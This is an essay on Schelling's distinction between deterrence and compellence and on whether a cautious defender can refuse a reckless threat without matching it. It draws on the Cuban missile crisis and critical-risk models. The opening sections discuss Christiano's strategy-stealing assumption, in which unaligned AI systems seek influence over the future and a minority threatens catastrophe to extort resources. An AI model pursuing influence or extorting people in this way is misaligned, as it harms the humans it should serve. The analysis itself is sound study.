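# Deterrence, Compellence and Whether a Defender Must Match a Reckless Threat

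## What is the problem with an opponent who is willing to risk catastrophe?

Deterrence is the threat of harm to keep an opponent from starting something, while compellence is the threat of harm to make an opponent act, stop or give something up. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction and coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, where he argued that compelling is usually harder than deterring. He was writing mainly about nuclear powers, but writers on artificial intelligence have since faced a similar problem of how a cautious party should respond when a less cautious one threatens a disaster that would ruin them both.

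Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people want), gives an example in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Suppose 99% of the agents in the world hold one set of values and 1% hold another. The 1% threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of everything. If the majority gives in, the minority gets fifty times its proportional share without building or trading anything to earn it.

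The example is an exception to a hopeful argument about a future in which some AI systems are unaligned, meaning that they pursue goals people do not share, while others work faithfully for people. The strategy-stealing assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans could use an analogous one and gain about as much. "Stealing" here means copying, so if the unaligned AI invests, builds factories and hires lobbyists, the humans' own AI can do the same, and the two differ only in how they eventually use what they gain. The influence must be flexible, meaning that people can decide later what to use it for.

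This assumption leads to a simple symmetry argument, which Christiano took from the researcher Jessica Taylor. Suppose an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and people have the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group can copy whatever the AI does, no group should end up with less influence than the AI, so people together should keep about 99% of the influence without having to be cleverer than the AI or strike first.

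Christiano put the assumption forward as something to assume for the purpose of an argument, as he explained in the discussion under the essay. Wei Dai, who pressed him hardest there, doubted that it was a safe default even for that. Dai pointed out that people sometimes fail to understand a subtle strategy and so cannot copy it. While his concern is about ability, the threat to destroy the world raises a different difficulty, because the majority may understand the strategy and be able to carry it out.

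The majority lacks the willingness to destroy the world. Taylor's symmetry argument suits a contest over a fixed total, where whatever one side loses the other gains. Destruction reduces the total to nothing, and while the 1% would forfeit only the hundredth they could have expected anyway, the 99% would forfeit everything else. If one of the 99 like-minded groups also threatened to destroy the world unless it got half, carrying out the threat would wipe out its own share and those of 98 other groups that want the same things, so nobody would have much reason to believe it. The group has the same resources and weapon as the minority, but it cannot make the same threat credible, purely because of what it values.

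Christiano treated recklessness as separate from the bargaining problem. An actor who minds a catastrophe less has an edge because it can take gambles that a more careful actor won't, even if it never makes a demand of anyone. For example, a haulier who skips brake inspections can underbid one who does them. Christiano was unsure how serious the bargaining problem was and thought the recklessness problem was probably minor. Both are one researcher's judgements and are not based on measurements.

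The more recent *Better Futures*, a 2025 essay series from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, is more pessimistic about threats. It describes Bob, who cares a great deal about animals, and Alice, who does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than it would have been without Alice. The essay adds that people with good values may be less inclined to make threats, in which case they could lose most of what they have through extortion even if nobody carries a threat out. This is Christiano's asymmetry with a smaller threat. Forethought finds threats to destroy something valuable less worrying than threats to create a specific harm, since the second kind generally gives the threatener more leverage for the same sacrifice. The group also concedes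 that it has not studied the subject in depth, and that others publish little because they fear that discussing threats will encourage them.

### Concede, refuse or match

The threatened side can respond in three ways. It can concede, giving the opponent what it asks for. It can refuse, keeping the present division without creating a comparable danger. Or it can match, creating a similar risk of shared disaster itself.

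Conceding probably averts the immediate catastrophe, but the majority is certain to lose a great deal. In Christiano's example, its share falls from 99% to 50%. The minority also keeps its weapon, so it could come back and demand half of what remains. Any other group of 1% with unusual values now knows how much it could gain from such a threat.

A defender who refuses a threat loses nothing if it is empty, but may lose everything if the opponent carries it out. Even much smaller threats can do serious harm when executed. Forethought considers a case where carried-out threats take up 1% of all resources. If harms and goods weigh equally, the future loses about two percentage points of its value, one because those resources produced no good and one because they did harm. But if harms weigh a hundred times as much as goods, the future contains 99 units of good and 100 of harm, which makes it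 worse than nothing overall. A policy of always refusing therefore depends on having good grounds to think that opponents will seldom follow through.

The strategy-stealing idea would suggest matching the threat, since matching is a form of copying. The majority might rig its own doomsday device and announce that it will go off unless the 1% withdraw their demand. This would give the majority leverage, because it could then offer to remove a danger of its own. But it would also raise the total risk. If each side independently creates a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. The majority also has more to lose than its opponent, and both sides know it. A rule of always matching reckless opponents would therefore push careful people into the kind of contest they are worst at, and make the world more dangerous whether they won or lost.

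Refusal may be a sounder reply than it looks. The argument for this depends on a few terms from the study of coercion.

### The vocabulary of threats

*Coercion*, which covers both deterrence and compellence, is influencing what someone does by threatening harm. Schelling contrasts it with brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book. A bulldozer can push through a crossroads regardless of what the other drivers want. An ordinary motorist who wants to go first can only threaten a collision, which would usually damage both cars, and hope that the other driver cares enough about his car or his limbs to give way. The threat works only if the other driver decides to yield. Tami Davis Biddle, in *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for military readers, describes what the coercer needs from the target as cooperation, though not of a friendly sort.

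Coercion also requires the two sides' interests to overlap enough that both prefer some outcome to the threatened harm. In Christiano's example, such an outcome exists if the 1% would rather have half the world than no world. There would be nothing to bargain about with someone who wanted the world gone, and only force would help.

*Deterrence* is a threat meant to keep an opponent from starting something. Biddle's example is a burglar alarm sign in front of a house. The householder only wants a passing burglar to keep walking.

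*Compellence* is a threat meant to make an opponent act, stop or give something up. One of Schelling's examples is a landlord who, rather than drag a tenant into the street, turns off the water and electricity until the tenant leaves. Threatening at midnight to call the police unless the neighbours turn their music down is also compellence, whereas warning them beforehand not to hold the party is deterrence. Schelling was not fond of the word, but he chose it because "coercion" covered both kinds of threat, "intimidation" did not focus on any particular behaviour, and the adjective for "compulsion", "compulsive", already meant something else.

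Both definitions depend on a *status quo*, which is what each side already has and does when a demand is made. If two neighbours disagree about the fence between their gardens, the one who wants it moved a metre is the *challenger* and the one who wants it left alone is the *defender*. These labels don't imply that either neighbour is in the right. The fence may have been in the wrong place for thirty years, and the challenger may have the deeds to prove it.

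*Credibility* is the degree to which the target believes that the threatener would carry out the threat. Larger threats are often less credible. If a father tells his quarrelling children that he will cancel a holiday he has already paid for and is looking forward to, they will rightly doubt him, but they will believe a threat of no television that night. A threat to destroy the world is the extreme case, believable only from someone who seems not to care much whether the world is destroyed.

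A threat also needs an *assurance*, a stated or implied promise that the target will not be harmed if he complies. "One more step and I shoot" works only if the target believes he won't be shot if he stands still. Schelling reports that he sometimes warned his children of unspecified consequences if they made him angry, and that one child ruined the effect by telling another, "Daddy's mad already," since children who expect to be punished anyway have no reason to behave.

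*Brinkmanship* is putting pressure on an opponent by creating a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. For example, two drivers might edge towards the same gap in heavy traffic. Neither would crash on purpose, but the closer they get, the more likely it is that someone's foot slips or someone misjudges the distance, and at some point one of them decides that the gap is not worth the risk. Brinkmanship partly solves the credibility problem, because a driver who would never deliberately ram another car may believably run a 2% risk of hitting it.

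Recklessness here means willingness to run a high risk of disaster, usually because one would lose little by it. It can give an opponent an advantage that has nothing to do with strength or skill. The driver of a rusty van, for example, has an advantage over the driver of a new car because he has less to lose in a collision. Schelling takes this idea to its limit when he remarks that a threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle, since an opponent with nothing at stake in a collision cannot be frightened by the prospect of one.

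A defender can deter by *punishment*, making the attacker suffer for the attack, or by *denial*, making the attack fail. The political scientist Glenn Snyder separated the two in 1960. Rushby (2025) recounts in *An introduction to deterrence by denial* that Snyder thought deterrence need not rest on a capacity to hurt, since an opponent who expects to gain nothing from a move has no reason to make it. Swan's book review, *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, gives an everyday example of denial, in which motorists secure their cars or leave no valuables in them so that thieves look for an easier target. Criminal law relies mostly on punishment. The state threatens shoplifters with a penalty rather than surrounding every shop with walls and armed guards.

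Several of the analysts whom Rushby surveys consider denial more reliable than punishment. Lawrence Freedman argues that a defender who has to carry out denial gains control of the situation, while one who has to punish is still trying to change the opponent's mind. Other analysts reply that the concept is vague and that denial may not be feasible against encroachments that fall short of open attack. Denial is particularly attractive against a reckless opponent, though, because it can stop an attack whether or not the opponent fears punishment.

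### The proposal

In these terms, Christiano's minority is trying to compel the majority to hand over 49 percentage points of the world that the majority would otherwise have. The majority only has to deter the minority from setting off the catastrophe. Schelling argued that compellent threats are usually harder to make work, because of who must move first and how clear the demand is. If he was right, the reckless side has the harder task. A party that only wants to keep what it has may be able to keep refusing without creating any comparable risk of its own.

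This does not guarantee safety. "Usually harder" allows for compellent threats that succeed, and for threateners who fail to get their way and then do what they threatened. Refusal also depends on deterrence, which requires either an opponent with something to lose or a defence good enough that what he feels does not matter. Christiano's 1% could lose their own small share and whatever they hoped to do with it, but that is not much.

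The example also leaves the status quo unclear. If the 99% already hold the resources, they are clearly defenders, like the neighbour who wants the fence left where it is. But the strategy-stealing argument concerns influence over the long-run future, much of which does not belong to anybody yet. When two parties divide land that neither has occupied, both are making claims, and it is hard to say which is only keeping what it has. The proposal is most plausible for things people visibly possess now, such as territory, institutions and their own lives, though whether an AI guarding those things could rely on it is a separate question.

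## Why did Schelling think deterring is easier than compelling?

Suppose a motorist parks his car across a narrow road to keep another driver from getting past. He can then do nothing, since only the other driver can cause a collision. If the other driver threatens to ram the parked car unless its owner moves it, a crash would do each of them the same harm as before. But the driver making the threat has to carry it out when he could still brake, and the owner can wait to see whether he means it.

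Schelling used this example in "The Art of Commitment" to introduce what he saw as the basic difference between deterring and compelling, which is who has to make the next move. A deterrer sets things up and waits, while a compeller has to act, or bind himself to act, before anything happens. The driver who wants to get through can still win, but only if he reaches a speed at which he can't stop in time while the other man still has time to pull away. If a car takes longer to start than to stop, he may never manage it. Schelling made the fairly modest claim that the compeller's task is "a degree more complicated". He was describing how the two kinds of threat work and did not count how often either succeeds.

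Schelling borrowed a term from accident law to describe the position the compeller is trying to reach. Before many accidents, there is a period when only one party can still prevent the collision. The doctrine of the "last clear chance" holds that party responsible. Schelling thought that when both sides dread a collision, the advantage often goes to whoever arranges the status quo in his own favour and leaves the last clear chance to the other. The Greek commander Xenophon, facing an attack he had not sought, drew up his men with an impassable ravine behind them, so that only the enemy could avoid a battle by withdrawing. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev supposedly made the same point about Berlin, which lay deep inside communist territory. When he remarked that the city was not worth a war, someone reminded him that it was not worth a war to him either. He agreed, but replied that it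 was the Western powers who would have to cross a frontier.

Schelling argued that if the target believes a deterrent threat, the harm that carrying it out would do to the threatener need not matter much. A pedestrian can stop a lorry by stepping off the kerb in front of it, although a collision would hurt him far more than the driver. The driver stops because he would rather not run anyone over and only he can now prevent it. A defender may therefore be able to deter a more reckless challenger, provided the defender has reached a position in which the challenger alone decides whether disaster happens. This assumes that the challenger wants to avoid disaster to some extent.

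### Trip-wires and bombs

The defender still has to persuade his opponent that he would fight. One solution is a trip-wire, an arrangement that triggers the response more or less automatically when someone crosses a line. During the Cold War the Western allies kept about 12,000 troops in West Berlin, 7,000 of them American, surrounded by Soviet forces that could have overrun them. Schelling asked what so few soldiers could do and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." An American government could hardly have ignored their deaths, so the garrison could protect the city even though it had no prospect of winning a battle for it.

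Real trip-wires are less certain to set off a war than the name suggests. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980, first published 1960) proposed thinking of the Western forces in Europe as a series of trip-wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily risk of general war rose as an attacker moved from one to the next. This also gave the defender some protection against his own mistakes. If he threatens certain war and the attacker advances anyway, he must either fight or be exposed as a bluffer. But if he has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, he can let that risk run and will probably avoid war.

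A defender can use a trip-wire to threaten harm out of all proportion to what it guards. If the trip-wire works, it never goes off, so a bigger explosion does the defender no extra harm. A compeller can't rely on a bigger threat in this way. If a man holds up a large bomb and promises to throw it unless somebody moves, nobody has much reason to believe him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Schelling illustrated this with the film of *A High Wind in Jamaica*, in which a pirate captain holds a knife to a captive's throat to find out where the money is. The captive keeps quiet because, as the mate points out, a man whose throat has been cut can't tell them anything, and both the captive and the captain know it.

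Often the only convincing way to commit to an action is to start it. Compellers therefore tend to apply a punishment *until* the target gives in, whereas deterrers promise to apply one *if* the target misbehaves. The landlord who cuts off the water is compelling in this way. When the punishment also hurts the compeller, he has to choose one he can bear until the target gives in, which rules out most of the really frightening options.

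Schelling imagined an extreme case in which a black box contains a roulette wheel that spins once a day and starts a total war if the wrong number comes up. Its owner shows the Russians that he can't switch it off and that it will run until they have met his demands. The daily chance of war then has to be low, because the box endangers everyone even while the Russians are complying.

If the Russians need ten days to comply, a 1% chance of war each day adds up to a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or a little under 10%, before they finish. With a 10% chance each day, the total is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The Russians would then probably get a war even if they gave in at once, so they would have less reason to give in, and the owner of the box would face the same 65% risk. Schelling observed that in ordinary deterrence, too large a threat may be superfluous but is not self-defeating.

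Nobody has such a box, but a passenger in a rowing boat can do something similar. If he threatens to tip the boat over and drown both of them unless the other man rows, the other man won't believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, the other man has reason to worry. This is brinkmanship, and it gives the compeller a way round the problem of the bomb. But Schelling added in a footnote that risky action of this kind does not necessarily win, unless the person who starts it can't stop it. The opponent can wait and hope that the rocking ends. The rocking does make the contest symmetrical, whereas previously the opponent had the defender's basic advantage, which is that he "would win by default if neither side acted".

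### Deadlines, distances and second demands

A deterrent threat such as "If you cross this line, we shoot" needs no deadline. It can stand indefinitely, and the deterrer hopes it will. A demand that someone act does need a deadline, because otherwise, as Schelling put it, "tomorrow never comes". If the deadline is too early, the target can't comply in time, and if it is too late, he needn't comply yet. The punishment must also be timed to fit the demand. Threatening to bomb Cuba next Thursday unless the Russians are out by next month would be no use, because the bombing would come before the deadline.

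In an intense crisis, which neither side can bear for long, the compeller has to ask for something the target can deliver within days, and that may not be what he really wants. Schelling cites a British air marshal's account of bombing the villages of rebellious Arab tribes, after warning the inhabitants to leave. The British wanted the tribes to stop raiding, which takes months to demonstrate. They demanded a fine and hostages as well, partly so that they could enforce the peace without bombing again.

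Anne-Marie Slaughter applies the point about deadlines to the South China Sea in her introduction to the 2020 edition of Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966). American warships had been sailing through waters that China was trying to make its own by building islands on mudflats. Slaughter thought the voyages could discourage China from firing on American ships but would never make it stop building, because they set no date by which it had to. The United States did set deadlines when it threatened higher trade sanctions. By her account, China then made concessions but didn't stick to them, so a deadline may be enough to get a promise but not to make the other side keep it.

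"Stop" is also a clearer instruction than "go back", because anyone told to go back can ask how far. The Soviets could see what the Berlin garrison was there to resist. If the same troops had pushed into East Berlin to make the Soviets give way, nobody could have told from the advance where they meant to stop. Schelling considered what would have happened if Western forces had tried to relieve Budapest in 1956, when Soviet troops were putting down the Hungarian uprising. If the Soviets had given up the city, the West might then have demanded the rest of Hungary, and perhaps more.

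Sometimes the compeller doesn't know exactly what he wants done. When the United States began bombing North Vietnam in 1965 to reduce its support for the Vietcong insurgents in the South, Schelling suspected that American officials could not tell which kinds of support mattered most or how far the North controlled the insurgents. They may have been demanding a result, like a father who tells his son to get better marks. The son may try and fail, or succeed by luck, so it is hard to say when he has complied.

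Compelling a government can also be harder than compelling an individual, because an individual only has to change his mind, while a government may have to change who is in charge. Schelling pointed out that Japan's surrender in 1945 depended as much on shifts of authority within its government as on anyone's change of heart. Hitler could not be coerced, and although the generals who plotted against him could have been, their plot failed. Deterring a government doesn't require its officials to resolve their disagreements, since governments usually do nothing when officials disagree.

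Even a target who knows exactly what a compeller wants can't be sure that more demands won't follow. A compeller who says "move back a mile and I won't shoot" is asking the target to trust that he won't then demand a second mile, and the target has to give up the first mile before finding out. A defender promises not to shoot if the other side stays put, and each day that passes without shooting confirms that promise. Schelling remarked that ordinary blackmailers also have trouble convincing their targets that they won't demand more. He thought a long record of keeping one's word would help, though someone who threatens catastrophe for gain is unlikely to have one. Experimenters have since tested how much assurances matter.

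### Giving way in public

Complying with a compellent threat usually has to be done in view of others, whereas a government that never attacks doesn't have to explain why. The Chinese communists could go on saying that they would take Quemoy, a small island held by their Nationalist enemies, when they were ready, and the Soviets could say that they had never meant to invade Western Europe. Nobody could be sure that American threats had stopped either of them, which spared both governments embarrassment but makes successful deterrence hard to count. If the Americans had left their base at Guantánamo after Fidel Castro turned off its water, everyone would have seen it as submission. Schelling noted that if a change in the weather had dried up the supply instead, they might have left without seeming to give in to anybody.

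So a compellent threat can make its own demand harder to accept. Quemoy had little value to the United States, and Schelling thought almost everyone in America would have been relieved if an earthquake had sunk it slowly into the sea. But Secretary of State John Foster Dulles held that evacuating it under duress would do the United States too much harm, and each increase in Chinese pressure strengthened American determination to stay.

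A compeller can make submission less embarrassing by stating his demands vaguely or in private. Schelling suggested this as one possible defence of President Lyndon Johnson, whom the press was criticising for not making clear what he wanted from North Vietnam. But a vague demand makes it harder for the opponent to know how far he must go to comply. Deterrers seldom face this choice, because they can say plainly where the line is and still let the opponent pretend he never wanted to cross it.

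A deterrent threat also usually has some connection with what it protects. The troops defending Berlin were in Berlin, so anyone attacking the city would have to attack them. Compellent pressure can be applied almost anywhere. Schelling considered how the Soviets might make Pan-American Airways stop flying to Berlin. They could harass its planes over the Pacific and announce the reason, but the airline would have less reason to believe that the harassment would end when the Berlin flights did, or that the Soviets wouldn't make other demands in the meantime. Harassing planes in the Berlin air corridor would show more clearly what the dispute was about and what its limits were.

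Schelling thought the perfect compellent threat would be one that the threatener could not stop once he had started it. It would do little harm if the target complied and great harm if he didn't, and it would end automatically on compliance. Only the target would then have the last clear chance to avert disaster, so it would not matter which side feared disaster more. Such a threat would cancel most of the defender's advantage. Schelling found it hard to think of significant international events that fit this description. An armed convoy on the motorway to Berlin might come close, because its government could not order it to turn round without intolerable damage to its reputation. More often the threatener can stop and the target knows it, so each waits for the other to back down.

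### The Cuban missile crisis

Schelling's fullest example of compellence, the Cuban missile crisis, was a success. In the late summer of 1962 the United States was trying to deter the Soviet Union from putting offensive weapons in Cuba. Coleman's *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4* records two public warnings. On 4 September the White House said that "the gravest issues would arise" if it found such weapons there, and nine days later President Kennedy said that the country would do whatever it had to do to protect its security. Neither warning specified a response, and the threat lacked the automatic quality of a trip-wire. The Soviets installed nuclear missiles anyway, and Schelling concluded that some part of the threat had been unclear or unconvincing.

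By 16 October, when Kennedy saw photographs of the missile sites, he was no longer in the deterrer's position. The Soviets could leave the missiles where they were, and Kennedy had to make the next move. Coleman reports that Kennedy's advisers at first leaned towards a military strike. But commanders could not guarantee that a strike would destroy every missile before the Soviets fired any, and the CIA was not sure that it had found all the sites. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a "quarantine".

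Schelling admired the blockade because it gave Kennedy back some of the advantages of deterrence. Once the warships were in place, they could wait. The Soviet government had about two days to tell its freighters whether to seek a collision, and it could reach them by radio, so it had the last clear chance to turn aside. Kennedy could physically have called off his navy, but doing so was virtually unthinkable after such a public declaration. The Soviets could turn a few ships around without losing too much prestige.

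As Schelling acknowledged, though, a blockade could not make the missiles go away. It kept out new deliveries while work on the existing bases continued. According to accounts collected by the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified government records, Kennedy sent his brother Robert, the attorney general, to talk to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on the evening of 27 October. According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Robert Kennedy said that the United States was determined to get rid of the bases, if necessary by bombing them, and asked for an answer the next day. He offered an assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba, and said that his brother was prepared to withdraw the American Jupiter missiles from Turkey in four or five months, as long as this stayed secret.

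Both men were careful about appearances. In the cable, Robert Kennedy calls the deadline "a request, and not an ultimatum", but in his own memoir he calls it "a statement of fact". Secrecy about Turkey let the Americans avoid visibly submitting, since the president did not want the public or his NATO allies to see him give in to blackmail. Khrushchev announced over the radio on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles.

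In 1966 Schelling could mention only a "widespread suspicion" that the Turkish missiles had been part of a bargain. The National Security Archive (2023) has since published records of how the United States carried out the bargain, including the dismantling of the last Jupiter missile in Turkey on 24 April 1963. The bargain makes the Cuban missile crisis a weaker example of successful compellence than it once seemed, because Khrushchev received something besides relief from the threat, and nobody can say whether the threat alone would have been enough. But it also supports the view that compelling is difficult, because the United States made a concession to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba even though it had far stronger forces in the Caribbean and had put its nuclear bombers and missiles on their highest alert short of war.

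The demand was also less clear than Schelling believed. He called it "perfectly clear", though he allowed that there might be some dispute about things left behind. Coleman describes deep uncertainty in Washington about what Khrushchev had agreed to. Khrushchev had promised to remove "the arms which you described as offensive", and American officials hoped that this covered the 42 Il-28 bombers on the island, slow old aircraft that could carry nuclear bombs to the south-eastern United States. Kennedy's proclamation of 23 October had listed bombers among the prohibited weapons, but Khrushchev may have meant only the missiles. The blockade stayed in force until 20 November, when the two governments reached an agreement that included the bombers. The Soviets could easily have seen this as a further demand, made after they had agreed to the first.

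### Where the distinction breaks down

Schelling warned that the contrast between passive deterrence and active compellence "should not be pressed too far". An opponent may not believe a deterrent threat until he has started attacking, and the defender then has to fight to show him that the conquest will do him more harm than it is worth. The Swiss of the fifteenth century earned a useful reputation partly from the way they lost battles. A defender who has to fight like this must act and suffer much as a compeller does, though he still wants only what he had before the attack.

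A deterrent line is not always clear, either. The Western commitment to West Berlin was hard to misread, but its commitment to the city as a whole was loose. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, Western governments could decide they had no obligation to knock it down, and Schelling thought the Soviets had probably expected this.

Getting an opponent to stop something he is already doing is partly compellence, because he has to change his behaviour and the threatener may have to act first. Schelling thought this was easier when the meaning of "stop" is obvious, as with spy flights or fishing inside a twelve-mile limit. It is harder to make an opponent stop supporting insurgents, because outsiders can neither define that support nor easily observe it. Challengers can also exploit the middle ground through blockades, harassment or salami tactics, in which each encroachment is too small to provoke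 the threatened response.

The defence analyst Mueller (2022) goes further, arguing that a threat meant to halt an invasion can be described as compelling the enemy to stop or as deterring him from advancing, and that the choice is pure semantics. He prefers to treat deterrence and compellence as opposite ends of a continuum. This seems right, but it weakens Schelling's argument less than one might expect, because his reasons are already matters of degree. A demand can be more or less clear, and compliance more or less humiliating. A threat near the middle should have some of the advantages of deterrence and lack others, so one has to examine the particular case rather than rely on a label.

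Schelling thought the difference between deterring and compelling may disappear once fighting starts. In the Korean War, for example, American troops often had to attack in the South, the country they had come to protect, and defend positions in the North, so their tactics would not show who had started the war. While territory is changing hands, holding it and retaking it call for much the same threats, and both sides may be trying to compel. The one difference he thought might survive is that the original holder can ask for the old boundary back, while the aggressor's demands may have no such obvious limit.

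## When can a defender refuse a more reckless opponent without matching the risk?

Suppose two farmers own the land in a valley below a dam. One lives in the valley and owns most of the land. The other lives on the hill above, owns a small strip of the valley and controls the dam. The hill farmer threatens to blow up the dam unless the valley farmer signs over two-fifths of his land.

His answer should depend on how likely he thinks a flood is. Say he values what he has now at 100, what he would have left after signing at 60, and a flooded valley at 0. Signing gives him 60 for certain. If he refuses, and the probability of a flood is p, he can expect 100 × (1 − p) + 0 × p. With p at 0.3 that comes to 70, so he does better to refuse, and with p at 0.5 it comes to 50, so he does better to sign. The two choices are equally good at p = 0.40. This figure is his *critical risk*, the highest probability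 of disaster he will accept before he prefers to give way. In general,

critical risk = (status quo − conceding) / (status quo − disaster)

The top of the fraction is what he would lose by conceding, and the bottom is what he would lose in a disaster. If the flood would drown his family as well as ruin his fields, he might value it at −900. He would then lose 1,000 in a flood, and his critical risk would be 40/1,000, or 0.04. He should refuse only if he is more than 96% sure that no flood will follow.

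The defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg took this approach in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture that the RAND Corporation published in 1968. The lecture describes a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept the result or punish. Glenn Snyder, who had earlier distinguished denial from punishment, applied critical risk to international crises with Paul Diesing in *Conflict Among Nations* (1977). On this view, a coercer needs the target's estimate of the danger to exceed its critical risk, and can either make the danger look greater or make concession less painful.

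### The advantage of having little to lose

The hill farmer has a critical risk too. His strip is worth 10 to him, and with the extra land he would have 50. A flood would leave him with 0 but no less, since his house is up the hill. Suppose the valley farmer is sure to give way unless the dam bursts first, and the risk of that is p. The hill farmer can then expect 50 × (1 − p) if he presses on, and he keeps his 10 if he backs down. He should press on as long as the risk is below 0.80.

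If the danger grows while each man waits for the other to lose his nerve, the valley farmer drops out when it reaches 4%, while the hill farmer would carry on to 80%. Even if the flood spared his family, the valley farmer would drop out at 40%. Schram and Kenkel (2024) use the term "contests of nerves" for models like this, in which each side makes nuclear war more or less likely by staying in a crisis or leaving it. In a pure contest of nerve, the more reckless side wins. Under the formula, each man's limit doesn't depend on whether he is the defender, so if both stood to gain and lose the same amounts, their limits would be equal.

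Christiano's example gives much the same result. If each 1% of the world counts as one unit, the majority would refuse up to a risk of 49/99, or about 0.49, and the minority would press on up to a risk of 49/50, or 0.98.

A defender can also have a high limit if conceding would be nearly as bad for him as disaster. In *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam* (1970), Ellsberg used this to explain why American threats worked over Cuba in 1962 but failed against North Vietnam a few years later. The Soviet Union gave way before the Americans had bombed anything, while North Vietnam, a small agricultural country, held out through years of bombing. Ellsberg pointed out that the Soviet leaders could take their missiles home without endangering their regime. Hanoi's leaders saw their struggle as vital, so their critical risk was much higher. They also had good reason to doubt that American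 voters would support extreme measures for long.

Ellsberg also noted that many of Kennedy's advisers in 1962 put the risk of nuclear war at around one in three. By the formula, anyone who knowingly ran that risk must have thought that backing down would be at least a third as bad as a nuclear war. Ellsberg, who had taken part in the crisis, thought it irresponsible to have pressed on while believing the risk was that high, even if the stakes were what the advisers believed.

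### After a final refusal

In a contest of nerve, the danger rises by itself while both sides wait, but here the dam stays up until the hill farmer decides to destroy it. Suppose the valley farmer has refused and will not change his mind. The hill farmer can no longer get the 50. He can blow up the dam and have 0, or go home and have 10. Carrying out the threat would leave him 10 worse off, so if he thinks only about what he can still get, he will go home.

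His critical risk of 0.80 is therefore a poor guide to the chance that he will use the dynamite. It measures how much risk he would run to get 50, and after a final refusal he can no longer get 50. This is the main reason to think that a cautious defender can refuse a reckless challenger without acting recklessly himself.

Ellsberg thought most threats were inherently implausible because they would be costly or irrational to carry out, and he listed four ways around this. The hill farmer could bind himself irrevocably, for instance with a timer that he can't stop. He could put up a forfeit, perhaps by handing a friend 15 to keep if the dam is still standing next week. Going home would then leave him with 10 − 15 = −5, which is worse than the 0 he would get from a flood. He could make the valley farmer unsure which choice would be rational for the hill farmer. Finally, he could appear irrational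 or, like Hitler in Ellsberg's example, actually be irrational.

In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev (2014) uses a small game to show how much a side can gain by committing itself to escalate. Two sides each decide whether to escalate. If only one does, it gains 1 and the other loses 1. If both do, each loses 5, and if neither does, nothing changes. In the equilibrium that Slantchev considers the most reasonable prediction, each side escalates with a probability of one in five. Both therefore escalate 4% of the time, and each side loses 0.2 on average. But if one side first makes it impossible for itself to back down, and the other sees this, the other does best to submit, and the committed side gains 1 for certain.

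The defender has to commit before refusing, and the opponent has to know about the commitment. If the valley farmer has already put his land in a trust that forbids him to sell, and the hill farmer sets his timer without knowing this, the dam blows up although neither man wanted it to. Slantchev gives the mobilisations of July 1914 as an example of both sides committing themselves. Railway timetables made mobilisation very hard to stop once begun, and each government hurried because it feared what the others would do if it waited.

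The hill farmer would also lose nothing by carrying out the threat if he placed no value on his strip. An opponent with no stake in the world would be in this position, but people with a great deal to lose can also put themselves in it by the way they think. *The Desperate Proposal Pattern* (Ellsberg, 1999) describes decision-makers who compare their options only by the chance of victory, whatever the costs. Ellsberg called this the Vince Lombardi principle, after the football coach's line that winning is "the only thing". To someone who thinks this way, every outcome short of winning is equally bad, so the status quo is worth no more than disaster and the formula gives a critical risk of 1.

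How far a defender can rely on the hill farmer's incentives depends on how sure he needs to be. Schram argues in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* that no state would deliberately launch a nuclear strike on an opponent able to strike back, unless its own existence was at stake, because doing so would be suicidal. This is plausible for governments with a country to lose. But McDermott and colleagues argue that human emotions can introduce chance into nuclear bargaining in ways that a cost-benefit calculation would not predict. A leader who has just been publicly refused may be angry enough to do something that gains him nothing. With a limit of 0.04, the valley farmer can refuse if he thinks one man in fifty would blow up the dam out of spite, but not if he thinks one in twenty would.

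### Small demands and further demands

A clever challenger will ask for less. Suppose the hill farmer demands a single field worth 4. The valley farmer would have 96 left if he gave it up, so his critical risk falls to 4/1,000, or 0.004. He should now refuse only if he is more than 99.6% sure that no flood will follow, and it is hard to be that sure of what anyone will do.

The smaller demand also gives the hill farmer less to gain. If the field is worth 4 to him as well, success would take him from 10 to 14, and he would press on only up to a risk of 4/14, or about 0.29. But this is some 70 times the valley farmer's limit, compared with 20 times for the larger demand, so asking for less makes the contest more unequal. In *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Sechser describes a coercer as trying to gain as much as he can without pushing his adversary past breaking point, and argues that coercers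 reduce their demands when they face a determined target.

The valley farmer may not believe that the hill farmer wants only one field. If he expects that giving it up will lead to demands for the rest of his land, he stands to lose 100 by conceding. His critical risk is then 100/1,000, or 0.10, which is 25 times what it was when he considered the one field alone. If he weighed each demand separately, he could give up the whole farm in 25 demands of 4, because no single field was worth a risk of much more than 0.004, even though he would have accepted a 10% chance of disaster to keep the farm.

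As an unpleasant consequence of Schelling's point about assurances, an extortionist can win a small concession more easily if the defender trusts him to stop there. A defender who doesn't trust the challenger to stop at one field will refuse at a risk of up to 10%, but one who believes the challenger's promise to stop will give way at 0.4%.

In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) give two reasons to expect an aggressor to make further demands after being paid. No court can enforce an agreement between an aggressor and his victim, so he can accept a large payment in return for peace and then ask for more. Payments may also make him stronger. They suggest that Nicholas II refused to share power with the Russian parliament in January 1917, when he might have been expected to welcome a compromise, because he feared that any concession would help his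 opponents extract the next one.

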